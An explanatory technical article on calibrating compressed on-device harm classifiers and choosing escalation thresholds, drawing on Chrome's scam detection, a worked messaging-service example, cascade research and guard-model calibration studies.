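# Calibrating compressed on-device models to set escalation thresholds

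## What an on-device score decides

Phones, browsers and other devices often carry a small machine-learning model that checks messages, web pages or images for scams and other harm. The model gives each item a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. In many designs, the score determines only whether the item stays on the device or goes to a stronger check. A model used this way is called a prefilter. Sending an item onward is called escalation, and the server model or human reviewer that then judges it is called the second stage.

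Choosing the score at which escalation begins is difficult because the model on the phone is usually a compressed version of the one its developers trained, and compression can change what a given score means. A threshold that suited the original model may then let through more harmful items than intended, or overwhelm the server with harmless ones.

### Why the model runs on the device, and why it can only escalate

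The most obvious reason to put the first check on the device is privacy, since most items never have to leave it. A prefilter also saves data-centre energy by moving most inference (running a trained model on new inputs) onto hardware that users already own. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, points out that inference happens billions of times over a model's life and takes a growing share of that energy. A third reason is speed. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, put the average life of a malicious website at under ten minutes, too short for Google's crawlers to be sure of visiting it. They add that some sites show crawlers a harmless page and show users the scam, so the user's own browser is the best place to check.

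Memory, battery and response time limit the size of an on-device model, and a small model makes more mistakes. Designers therefore use it as a prefilter, which decides only whether to escalate a message to a second stage for the final decision. Wrongly escalating a harmless message causes one unnecessary check and some loss of privacy, whereas if the same model could delete messages, somebody would lose a real one. The second stage also has information that the phone lacks, such as a website's reputation across many users.

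The prefilter's decision is final for any item that scores below the threshold, because nobody looks at that item again and the operator gets no signal that anything went wrong. The device is also outside the operator's control. In January 2026 TechRadar reported that a test version of Chrome had added a switch to turn off its on-device scam model. An attacker can also copy such a model from a phone and study its weights for as long as they like.

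A prefilter escalates different inputs from the cascades that much of the research describes. In the usual cascade, Huang explains, the small model answers when it is confident and passes on the inputs it is unsure about. It would keep a message that is 97% likely to be a scam, whereas a prefilter would escalate it. Methods for setting cascade thresholds therefore need adapting for a prefilter. Huang adds that conventional cascades choose their thresholds by rules of thumb, tuned for accuracy, with no formal guarantee.

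### Chrome's scam check

Google's Chrome browser runs an on-device check for tech support scams at large scale. Google announced the check in May 2025. In these scams, a web page persuades people that their computer has a virus to sell them useless services or gain remote access. Many such pages take over the full screen and disable the keyboard and mouse.

As Bawa and colleagues describe it, the process starts when a page does something typical of these scams, such as using the keyboard lock API, a browser function that lets a page capture key presses. Chrome then gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for devices, and queries it for signals such as the page's intent. If the user has opted into Enhanced Protection mode, Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Safe Browsing combines them with other information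 about the site and returns a verdict, and Chrome shows a warning if the page is probably a scam. The post gives no miss rate for the whole system and no figure for how often pages trigger the process.

Google rolled out the warnings cautiously. According to its *Chrome 137 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025), version 134 collected the brand name and a summary of intent from pages that triggered keyboard lock, and version 135 added warnings. Google did the same for a second trigger, based on the server's own reputation scores, with data collection in version 137 and warnings in 138. This order lets an operator compare the signals with the server's verdicts before they affect users.

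Here the trigger determined what to escalate, and the language model, Gemini Nano, only supplied evidence. A later check on Android is closer to a pure prefilter. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a detector that runs on the device and uses a page's visual features. When it finds a likely scam, Chrome requests the final verdict from Safe Browsing.

Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google moved the Gemini scam check for Enhanced Protection users from the device to a server. It is unclear whether the visual check on Android changed too. The server model returns the brand that the page represents, the page's intent and a scam likelihood score, according to ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026), and Safe Browsing still makes the final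 decision from these and other signals. The check now also covers fake antivirus and fake browser-update scams. Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* had earlier described plans to extend the Gemini Nano version to fake-virus and fake-giveaway sites. The wider coverage arrived with a stronger server model, which suggests that the small model had come to limit what the check could cover.

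After the move, Chrome still has to decide which pages to escalate to the stronger model. Google says that Chrome sends page text for analysis only when a site shows high-confidence scam indicators, and that it neither logs nor retains the text. Escalation now discloses the text of the page, whereas the 2025 design sent a short summary. A strict test for escalation protects privacy and saves server time, but it also keeps scams without strong early indicators from reaching the model best able to recognise them.

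Chrome's warnings also now come in two grades. A "suspicious site" warning appears when Google is less confident and harm is possible, and a full-page red warning appears when Google is confident that a site is dangerous. Jasika Bawa, the Chrome product manager, said that the tailored design lets Google safely show more warnings. In any system of this kind, an operator can set a lower score threshold for a milder action.

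### The terms, in a worked example

The examples from here on use the same figures for an invented messaging service. A classifier on users' phones scores 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The server can check 20,000 messages a day and catches 90% of the harmful ones that reach it. One missed harmful message costs the service as much as 200 escalations.

The phone escalates a message if its score is at or above the escalation threshold. The escalation rate is the share of all messages that the phone escalates, and the server's capacity caps it at 2%. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases escalations.

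Suppose that the threshold fills the server's capacity exactly and that the prefilter's miss rate is 10%. Then 100 harmful messages stay on the phones and 900 reach the server, which catches 810 and misses 90, so 190 get through in all. If the phones had picked 20,000 messages at random, only about 20 harmful ones would have reached the server, and it would have caught 18.

Even so, 19,100 of the 20,000 escalated messages are harmless. This is expected, because only one message in a thousand is harmful and 100 misses cost as much as the server's entire daily load. In such a service, the escalation threshold belongs far below 0.5, at a score of a few per cent or less.

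A risk tier is a band of scores between two thresholds, with one prescribed action, and the service has three tiers. The phone leaves messages below the escalation threshold alone. Messages from that threshold up to a harm probability of 50% go to the server check, and those at 50% or more go to priority human review. Both upper tiers count as escalation.

### Calibration and ranking

The boundary at 50% only makes sense if a score of 0.5 really means an even chance of harm. That property is calibration. A model is calibrated when, for every score s that it gives,

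P(harmful | score = s) = s.

Among all messages with a score of 0.2, in other words, one in five is harmful.

Research papers often use a slightly different definition of calibration, which Huang states: among predictions made with confidence r, a share r is correct. Confidence here means the probability of whichever class the model favours. With two classes, a message with a harm score of 0.1 is predicted harmless with confidence 0.9, and a message with a score of 0.9 is predicted harmful with the same confidence, so the definition groups them together. Errors can cancel out within that group. Suppose there are 100 messages at each score, and 20 of the low-scoring ones and all of the high-scoring ones are harmful. The model is right 180 times out of 200, exactly 90%, so it meets the definition. Yet messages at 0.1 are harmful twice as often as their score implies. Escalation thresholds lie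 at this low end, so a prefilter's calibration has to be defined by how often messages at each score are harmful.

Ranking is separate from calibration. A model ranks well if it scores harmful items above harmless ones, whatever the actual scores are. An example in which only four messages exist is enough to show the difference.

| Message | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
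| 1 | harmful | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Model A ranks the messages perfectly but is badly calibrated, since its scores average 0.025 while half the messages are harmful. A threshold of 0.025 separates harmful messages from harmless ones without error, but a threshold of 0.5 escalates nothing. Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless, because any threshold escalates all four messages or none. Huang makes the same point about a model that ignores its input and spreads its confidence evenly over equally common classes. The equivalent in the messaging service is a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.001. Model C combines perfect ranking with perfect calibration, which no real classifier does on difficult data.

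Bad calibration is the easier fault to fix. A function that raises Model A's scores while keeping their order can match them to observed frequencies without retraining the model. No such function helps Model B, because its scores don't distinguish between messages.

Calibration hardly matters for a single threshold chosen by counting labelled messages on the model that will run, and Model A works well with its threshold in the right place. Calibration matters when someone derives the threshold from costs, which requires probabilities, or defines a tier as "50% or more". It also matters when a new version of the model keeps the old threshold.

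Corrections often adjust the logit, which is the model's score before it is converted to a probability between 0 and 1. For a probability p, the logit is ln(p/(1-p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.001 becomes about -6.9. The same change in the logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 0.7 to the logit raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.67 and one of 0.01 to about 0.02. The second change is small in absolute terms, but it doubles the stated risk, and if the threshold lies between those two values, it determines whether the device sends the message to the server.

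### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. In the basic version, software divides each weight by a scale factor, rounds the result to a whole number (from -128 to 127 at 8 bits) and multiplies it by the scale factor again, which leaves most weights slightly different from their original values.

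Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model. The pruned model needs less memory and computation, but it has fewer parameters to represent how likely each answer is.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can come close to the teacher's accuracy without matching its calibration. Huang explains that this happens because the usual training objective does not explicitly align the two models' confidence on individual inputs.

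Developers often combine these methods, and the resulting model runs on many kinds of phone, whose software and chips may do the arithmetic slightly differently. A build is one exact compressed model file together with the software and hardware that run it. The relation between score and harm is definite only for a particular build, so a measured miss rate applies only to the build it was measured on.

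## Choosing what the threshold must achieve

An operator can set the escalation threshold to minimise total cost, to stay within the second stage's capacity, or to keep the miss rate under a limit. These aims usually lead to different thresholds and need different data. Only the cost calculation relies on calibrated probabilities, so the aim also determines how much calibration work is worthwhile.

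### Cost, capacity and miss rate

The cost threshold is the score at which the expected saving from an escalation equals its cost. In the messaging service, escalating a message prevents a miss only if the message is harmful, which has probability p, and the server then catches it, which happens 90% of the time. Preventing a miss is worth 200 escalations. Escalating therefore pays when

p × 0.9 × 200 > 1,

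or when p is above 1/180, about 0.0056. Even a message that is 99% likely to be harmless is worth checking.

This formula leaves out harmless messages that the server blocks by mistake. If the server blocks one harmless message in 1,000 and each such error is as bad as 50 escalations, every escalation becomes about 5% worse and the threshold rises only to 0.0058.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning. *Preparing for the bedside*, which concerns a model that predicts postpartum depression, puts the threshold below 0.5 because following up a patient does little harm at a tolerable cost. It compares thresholds by their net benefit,

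true positives/n − (false positives/n) × P/(1−P),

where n is the number of patients and P is the threshold probability. The factor P/(1−P) sets how much a false alarm counts against a correct one. At P = 1/180 it equals 1/179, so 179 needless checks cancel out one harmful message that the phones escalate.

Settings designed for a threshold of 0.5 can fail badly at a threshold as low as 0.0056. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a safety filter that escalates scores within a margin of its threshold. In the paper's example, which uses a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the extra checks then take up most of the running time. With a threshold around 0.0056, even a margin of 0.05 would escalate nearly every message in the service.

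The server can check 20,000 of every 1,000,000 messages, so the capacity threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores. The operator can find it by sorting the scores of an unlabelled sample. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends tying alert thresholds to resources such as beds and staff, and testing how the best threshold changes with those resources. However, resetting the threshold to the 98th percentile each day keeps escalations at 2% of messages, no matter how many are harmful. If a scam campaign triples the number of harmful messages, the threshold will rise, even though the cost calculation would justify escalating more.

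To miss at most 5% of harmful messages, the operator sorts the scores of known harmful messages and sets the threshold so that no more than 5% fall below it, which is at most 10 in a sample of 200. The miss rate on future messages may still exceed 5% because the sample is finite. A later section covers thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate.

The 5% limit also covers only the phones' misses. If the phones escalate 95% of harmful messages and the server catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%. *Agentic Security* (2026), on automated security testing, warns that separately measured catch rates for two stages can be multiplied only if the stages' errors are independent. Two models from one family tend to fail on the same inputs. The messaging service avoids part of this problem because its 90% refers to messages that the phones escalated. But that figure may change with the threshold,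 since lowering it adds harmful messages that the phones scored lower, and the server may miss more of these.

Messages that receive no score also need a rule. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a fast screen for attacks and faults in water networks. The screen can close a case only if it judges the case harmless, because dismissing a real attack or fault is the most serious error. If the call to the screening model fails, the case always goes to review. A phone whose classifier crashes should likewise escalate the message, and the operator has to reserve some server capacity for such cases.

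### When the aims conflict

Suppose the phones' scores are calibrated and the operator has counted the outcomes at each threshold on a typical day. The total cost in the table is one unit per escalation plus 200 for each harmful message that gets past the phones or the server. With no escalation, the total would be 200,000.

| Aim | Threshold | Messages escalated | Harmful messages among them | Miss rate | Total cost |
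|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within capacity | 0.010 | 20,000 | 900 | 10% | 58,000 |
| Minimise cost | 0.0056 | 24,000 | 930 | 7% | 56,600 |
| Miss at most 5% | 0.002 | 30,000 | 950 | 5% | 59,000 |

The threshold must first keep escalations within the server's capacity, because escalating a message doesn't protect anyone until the server checks it. At a threshold of 0.0056, the phones would send 4,000 more messages a day than the server can check, so for now the threshold has to be 0.010.

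The cost calculation then shows whether to buy more capacity. A message with a score of 0.010 has a 1% chance of being harmful, so checking it saves 1.8 times what it costs. More checks are worthwhile until the server handles 24,000 a day. If the cost threshold had been higher than the capacity threshold, the operator should have left some capacity unused, because the privacy loss and computing expense of the extra checks would have outweighed the savings.

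If a law, a contract or a public promise sets the limit on misses, the operator has to pay for 30,000 checks a day. An operator who chose the 5% limit themselves should check what it implies about the cost of a miss. At the threshold of 0.002, an escalation saves only 0.36 of its cost. A threshold that low makes sense only if a miss costs as much as about 556 escalations, so either the target is too strict or the estimate of 200 escalations per miss is too low.

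Every threshold implies a relative weight for misses and escalations in this way, and the capacity threshold treats one miss as being as bad as about 111 escalations. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) state the general result that, under mild assumptions about the data, any cap on the share of inputs that go to a second model leads to the same best rule as some penalty per escalation.

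The totals in the table differ by only about 4%. Near the threshold with the lowest total, a moderate error in the estimated costs makes little difference, so an operator can reasonably choose on other grounds. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a practical way to do this. Developers show clinicians the number of alerts, the share of alerts that are correct and the share of cases caught at several thresholds, and the clinicians choose a workable one.

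### When calibration is worth the effort

Setting the capacity threshold requires an unlabelled sample of scores, and setting the miss-rate threshold requires a sample of harmful messages. Under either threshold, only the order of the scores determines which messages are escalated. If compression halved every score, an operator who recalculated these thresholds on the compressed model would escalate the same messages as before. The cost threshold would stay at 0.0056, but messages with that score would have a true harm probability of about 0.011. With that threshold, the phones would escalate just under 20,000 messages instead of 24,000.

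An operator can also minimise cost without calibrated scores by trying every threshold on labelled messages and adding up the costs, but this takes a lot of labelling. Near the cost threshold, only one message in 180 is harmful, so finding 100 harmful examples there means labelling about 18,000 messages. The sample also has to contain harmful and harmless messages in realistic proportions, whereas estimating the miss rate requires only harmful ones.

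Calibration is therefore worth the effort when the operator expects to change the threshold without collecting new labels. If a better server catches 95% of harmful messages, the cost threshold becomes 1/190, or 0.0053, and an operator with calibrated scores can apply it at once. Burleigh (2026) adds in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that a threshold on calibrated scores is more likely to work in a new setting.

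### The best rule depends on both models

The cost calculation above uses one catch rate for every message, although a real second stage does better on some messages than on others. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best rule for a cascade of two classifiers when that is so. They minimise the share of wrong final answers plus a charge c for each input that goes to the second model. The best rule is to escalate input x when

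P(second model correct | x) − P(first model correct | x) > c.

The left side is the expected reduction in errors from escalating x, and the right side is the price.

Most cascades escalate based only on the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this is enough if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input.

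They also identify cases where confidence alone fails. In one experiment, the first model recognised all the classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, while the second had trained on every dog image but only 2% or 4% of the others. Escalating on confidence alone sent the second model many images without dogs, which it handled badly. In another, they gave some classes random labels, so neither model could do well on them, and escalating those images wasted the budget. A third failure occurred when the mix of classes changed between training and use.

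Using the second model's confidence would solve the problem, but it would require running that model on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network on the first model's outputs to predict which inputs the second model would handle better. This improved accuracy in all three settings, though the network could overfit its training data.

In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) added a tiny model that reads only the input and predicts how confident the large model would be. They combined its prediction with signals from the small model's internal layers. This cut escalations by up to 42.5% on multiple-choice questions, using the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

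For a prefilter, the equivalent rule is to escalate when p × k(x) is above 1/200, where k(x) is the server's catch rate on messages like x. If the server catches 90% of scams in English but only 30% in another language, the thresholds for p are 0.0056 and 0.0167. Speakers of the second language would then get fewer and less effective checks. A separate miss-rate limit for each language would prevent them from getting fewer checks, but many of the extra checks would catch nothing until the server improved.

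### How much a miscalibrated score can cost

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, put a limit on the damage from miscalibration. In their cascade, the small model's answer stands if its confidence s reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise the large model runs. They derive τ from the large model's error rate and running cost. They then compare this rule with an ideal one that has the same s but also uses η(s), the true share of correct answers at that confidence. The threshold rule's extra loss is at most

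E|η(s) − s|,

which is the average calibration error over all inputs.

The two rules disagree only when s and η(s) lie on opposite sides of τ, and the wrong choice then incurs a loss of |η(s) − τ|. Because τ lies between s and η(s), this loss is at most |η(s) − s|. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

This version assumes the large model's expected loss is the same at every value of s. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and add a second term to the bound, the average difference between the large model's actual loss and the value used to set τ. Neither version accounts for the error from estimating these quantities on a limited sample.

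The same argument applies to a prefilter, but the size of the possible loss depends on the costs involved. In the messaging service, an error of 0.01 in the harm probability can change the estimated value of a check by the cost of 1.8 escalations, so the extra cost per message is at most the average calibration error times the cost of 180 escalations.

That is a weak guarantee when harm is rare. Suppose a fault divides every calibrated score by 1,000. The ranking doesn't change, and the average calibration error is just under 0.001 because only one message in 1,000 is harmful. But every score is now below the 0.0056 threshold, so the phones escalate nothing and the daily cost rises from 56,600 to 200,000. This increase is still within the bound, which is almost 180,000.

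A prefilter can thus have a very low average calibration error and still have stopped working. Large errors away from the threshold may not matter at all. For example, if the threshold is below 0.6, a message with a true harm probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.6 still goes to the second stage.

### Evidence from cascade experiments

Recent experiments mostly test cascades in which the small model can give the final answer, on tasks where no outcome is as rare as harm is in the messaging service. Their results on confidence signals are relevant to a prefilter, but a prefilter may not achieve the same savings.

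Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with a small model of 8 billion parameters and a large one of 26 billion. They corrected each model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one fitted number. The cascade answered 70.4% of questions correctly, against 69.1% for the large model alone, and avoided about 47% of calls to the large model. Total computation, measured by parameter count, fell by only 16% because the small model ran on every question.

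Calibration can account for only part of the gain in accuracy, because the method also combines the two models' answers on some questions. A rival cascade used the uncalibrated gap between the small model's scores for its top two answers, and averaged 69.7% accuracy at nearly the same cost. On these tasks, a good ranking with a tuned threshold was almost as accurate as the full method.

A poor ranking is harder to work around. Burleigh used 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown they understood a mathematical idea, each labelled by three experts. Small models from three families gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and low-confidence decisions went to a larger model of the same family. For each family, Burleigh looked for the threshold that escalated the fewest decisions while keeping agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's. The measure was Cohen's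 kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Family | AUROC of small model's confidence | Share escalated | Kappa of cascade | Kappa of large model | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.857 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT | 0.757 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
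| Gemini | 0.678 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The small Gemini model used only three different confidence values, all close to 100. No threshold could separate its errors well enough to meet the 0.02 target. Its cascade was the only one with a statistically detectable loss, but it still did better than the small model alone, which had a kappa of 0.740.

The Claude result is less conclusive than it looks, because the confidence interval for the cascade's loss reaches 0.039, which exceeds the 0.036 gap between the small Claude model alone and the large one. Burleigh attributes the GPT cascade's high escalation rate to the small model understating its confidence, but searching over all thresholds cancels out any uniform understatement. The weaker ranking and the small model's lower accuracy are likelier causes.

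Even a confidence score that ranks the small model's errors well may be of little use. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for the accuracy that a two-model cascade gains over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

a₁(1−a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1−a₂)(A₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence score for predicting whether the first model is correct, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for predicting whether the second model is correct. If the accuracies are 70% and 85% and A₁ is 0.8, the gain is about 5 percentage points when A₂ is 0.6. It is half that when A₂ is also 0.8, because the second model also gets many of the escalated questions wrong.

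Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. He held A₁ at 0.9 and made the scores depend increasingly on how hard a question was for all the models. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain over random escalation at the first stage fell from 3.9 points to −1.1. A prefilter could have a similar problem if its score is high for obvious scams and low for the disguised ones that the server could still have recognised.

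In the same study, which used eight candidate models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of confidence score, two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. On this evidence, improving the confidence score or the second stage should come before adding a third stage.

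Further training of the small model can improve the score. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Gatekeeper, which trains the model further after it has learned its task. The method uses two penalties. The first pushes the model towards more confidence in the correct answer when it is right, and the second pushes it towards equal probabilities for all answers when it is wrong. A setting α between 0 and 1 gives weight α to the first penalty and 1 − α to the second.

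Rabanser and colleagues tested pairs of image classifiers, language models and models that handle both images and text. They measured how much of the possible improvement over random escalation each cascade achieved. Low values of α gave the best escalation decisions but made the small model less accurate overall. On two sets of school science questions, they report improvements by factors of 7 and 10 over the same model without Gatekeeper, although such ratios depend heavily on how weak the starting point was.

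A loss of accuracy matters less in a prefilter, as long as harmful messages still score above harmless ones. With two classes, equal probabilities mean a score of 0.5, so the training would push harmful messages the model had judged harmless far above a threshold of 0.0056. It would also pull scores away from the true probabilities of harm, so the operator would have to recalibrate them before using a threshold based on cost.

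## Measuring calibration where the threshold lies

An operator who uses the cost threshold of 0.0056 needs to know whether about one in 180 messages with that score is harmful. Published calibration figures rarely show this, because they average over all scores and most messages score far from the threshold. The operator also has to count harmful messages in a narrow band of scores around the threshold.

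### Collecting scores and labels

The scores must come from the compressed build that users will get, not from the full-precision original. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of content moderators, left one model out of its main ranking partly because that model had run at 16-bit precision on three test sets and in quantized form on the other four.

If the classifier is a language model, the prompt is part of the build too. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt. Before the swap, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 missed 80% of the harmful items in a set of moral judgements and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After the swap, it missed 2% of the harmful items and flagged 73% of the harmless ones.

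The labelled messages should be ones that nobody has used to train the model, correct its scores or set its threshold. The proportion of harmful messages also matters. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and a model that is perfectly calibrated on one of these can be badly calibrated in use. The odds of harm in such a benchmark are 999 times those in the messaging service. If the scores of harmful items, and those of harmless items, are distributed the same way in both places, a score at which half the benchmark's items are harmful corresponds to one harmful message in 1,000 in the service. The cost threshold lies at the score where about 85% of the benchmark's items are harmful.

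Choosing messages by their score doesn't cause this distortion. The phones score every message anyway, so the operator can label many messages from the score bands near the threshold and few from the rest, then weight each band by its share of traffic. But messages below the threshold normally stay on the phone, so the operator needs users who agree to share a sample of them.

### Reliability diagrams and summary figures

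A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. The operator sorts the labelled messages into bins by score and plots the share of harmful messages in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the scores understate the risk.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. In the form that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives for two classes, it is

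ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |h_b − s_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number of items, h_b is the share of harmful items in the bin and s_b is their average score.

Studies of safety classifiers often compute ECE from confidence and accuracy instead of from harm scores, which groups very low harm scores with very high ones. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that with two classes, confidence never falls below 0.5, so half the bins are empty. A prefilter's diagram should use the harm score.

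The standard bins have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In the messaging service, at least 99% of messages would fall into the first bin, along with every escalation threshold discussed so far. The equal-count variant puts the same number of items in each bin. This spreads out the low scores, but with ten bins, the top one would hold the 100,000 highest-scoring messages of the day. These would range from the most obvious scams to messages scoring below 0.002, so all three thresholds would still share a bin. Narrow bins around the thresholds work better, with the diagram plotted on logarithmic axes.

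Two other summary figures need no bins. With p for an item's score and y equal to 1 if the item is harmful and 0 otherwise, they are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

log loss = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The Brier score and log loss both reward good ranking and good calibration. They differ most on confident mistakes. If a harmful message's score falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its contribution to the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, but its contribution to log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Log loss is therefore better for detecting that a prefilter scores some harmful messages far too low. A harmful message with a score of exactly 0 makes log loss infinite, so software usually replaces such scores with a tiny positive number, which a report should give.

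When harm is rare, ECE, Brier score and log loss are all small, even for a useless classifier. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.001 has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of about 0.001 and a log loss of about 0.008. A model's figures are meaningful only in comparison with that baseline.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

ECE weights each bin by its size, and few items lie near the threshold. Suppose that harm is more common in another service, which escalates scores of 0.10 or more, and that 2% of its items score about 0.08 but 38% of those are harmful. These scores are 30 percentage points too low, and for every million items, 7,600 harmful ones stay on users' devices. This adds only 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 to ECE. If the model were perfectly calibrated everywhere else, its ECE would be far lower than that of any safety classifier discussed below.

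Errors of opposite sign can also cancel within a bin, which makes ECE too low. Chance makes it too high, because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so random gaps in different bins don't cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 100 items with a true harm rate of 20%, the average gap from chance alone is about 3 percentage points. This effect shrinks with more items, so an ECE from 2,000 items for the compressed model isn't comparable to one from 50,000 for its parent. Both models should score the same items, with the same bins.

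Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer items in each, so each bin's estimate is noisier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as highly sensitive to choices such as the number of bins. It also states that no estimator of squared ECE is guaranteed to be close to the true value without some assumption about the data.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proposed a measure that suits thresholds better. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest value, over all bands of scores I, of

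|E[(y − p) × 1(p in I)]|,

where 1(p in I) equals 1 for items in the band and 0 for the rest. It compares the number of harmful items in a band with the number that the scores predict, as a share of all items. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. Rossellini and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm it can do to decisions. If the costs of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, applying any cost threshold to the scores loses at most twice this error, compared with the best correction that keeps the scores in order.

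Like ECE, Cutoff Calibration Error shrinks when a band holds few items. The average error inside a band can be as large as the Cutoff Calibration Error divided by the band's share of traffic. In the messaging service, 1% of messages score between 0.002 and 0.010, so with an overall value of 0.0001, the average error in that band could be one percentage point, twice the true harm rate of 0.5%.

### How many labels the band needs

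The operator can check calibration in the band directly by adding up the scores of the labelled messages in it and comparing the total with the number labelled harmful. The total is the number of harmful messages the model predicts.

Rare harm makes this check expensive. To estimate a harm rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

labelled messages. For a rate of 0.56% and a margin of 0.2 points, n is about 5,300. Only about 30 of those messages would be harmful, and the estimate would run from 0.36% to 0.76%. That is a wide range, but it would reveal scores that are wrong by a factor of two. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or about 21,000.

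All 5,300 messages have to come from the band. If the band holds 1% of traffic, an operator who picks messages at random from the whole service would have to label 530,000 to get that many. Selecting messages by score makes the check practical because the operator labels only those in the band.

Labelling mistakes can distort the measured rate. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless message in 500 as harmful, the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, the entire margin. Such mistakes are plausible. When Hu had two language models relabel 150 benchmark items, Cohen's kappa between their labels and the original ones was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from one source, it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although kappa between the two models' labels was 0.91. Reviewing every message marked harmful a second time takes little work, because there are only a few dozen.

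### What studies of guard models found

Most evidence on calibration in this field concerns guard models, language models that classify prompts to a chatbot or its replies as safe or unsafe. Many are too large to run on a phone, and the results below come from public test sets with a far higher share of harmful content than ordinary traffic.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets, ranging from 4.4% to 33.8% for WildGuard on prompts.

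On prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With an F1 score that high, WildGuard misclassified at most about 13% of the prompts, so overconfidence can't account for all of the ECE. WildGuard must have been underconfident in many of its correct answers. Liu and colleagues urged developers to report calibration whenever they release a guard model.

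Hu's benchmark, *Safety-Flag*, combines about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing datasets. It covers six general-purpose models and four guard models. The table shows four of the general-purpose models at their default decisions.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
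| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |

OLMo has the lowest ECE in the table but misses over half of the harmful items. Its ECE is almost the same with equal-count bins (0.124), so the choice of bins doesn't explain the low ECE. When the items are split by true label, OLMo's ECE is 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, while Llama's is 0.730 and 0.030, respectively.

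Hu then compared the models by expected cost,

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Qwen2.5 32B was cheapest under most conditions. OLMo was cheapest when at most 5% of items were harmful, because its few false alarms then counted for more than its many misses. A higher cost per miss favoured models that missed less, and Gemma came first only when harm was both common and costly.

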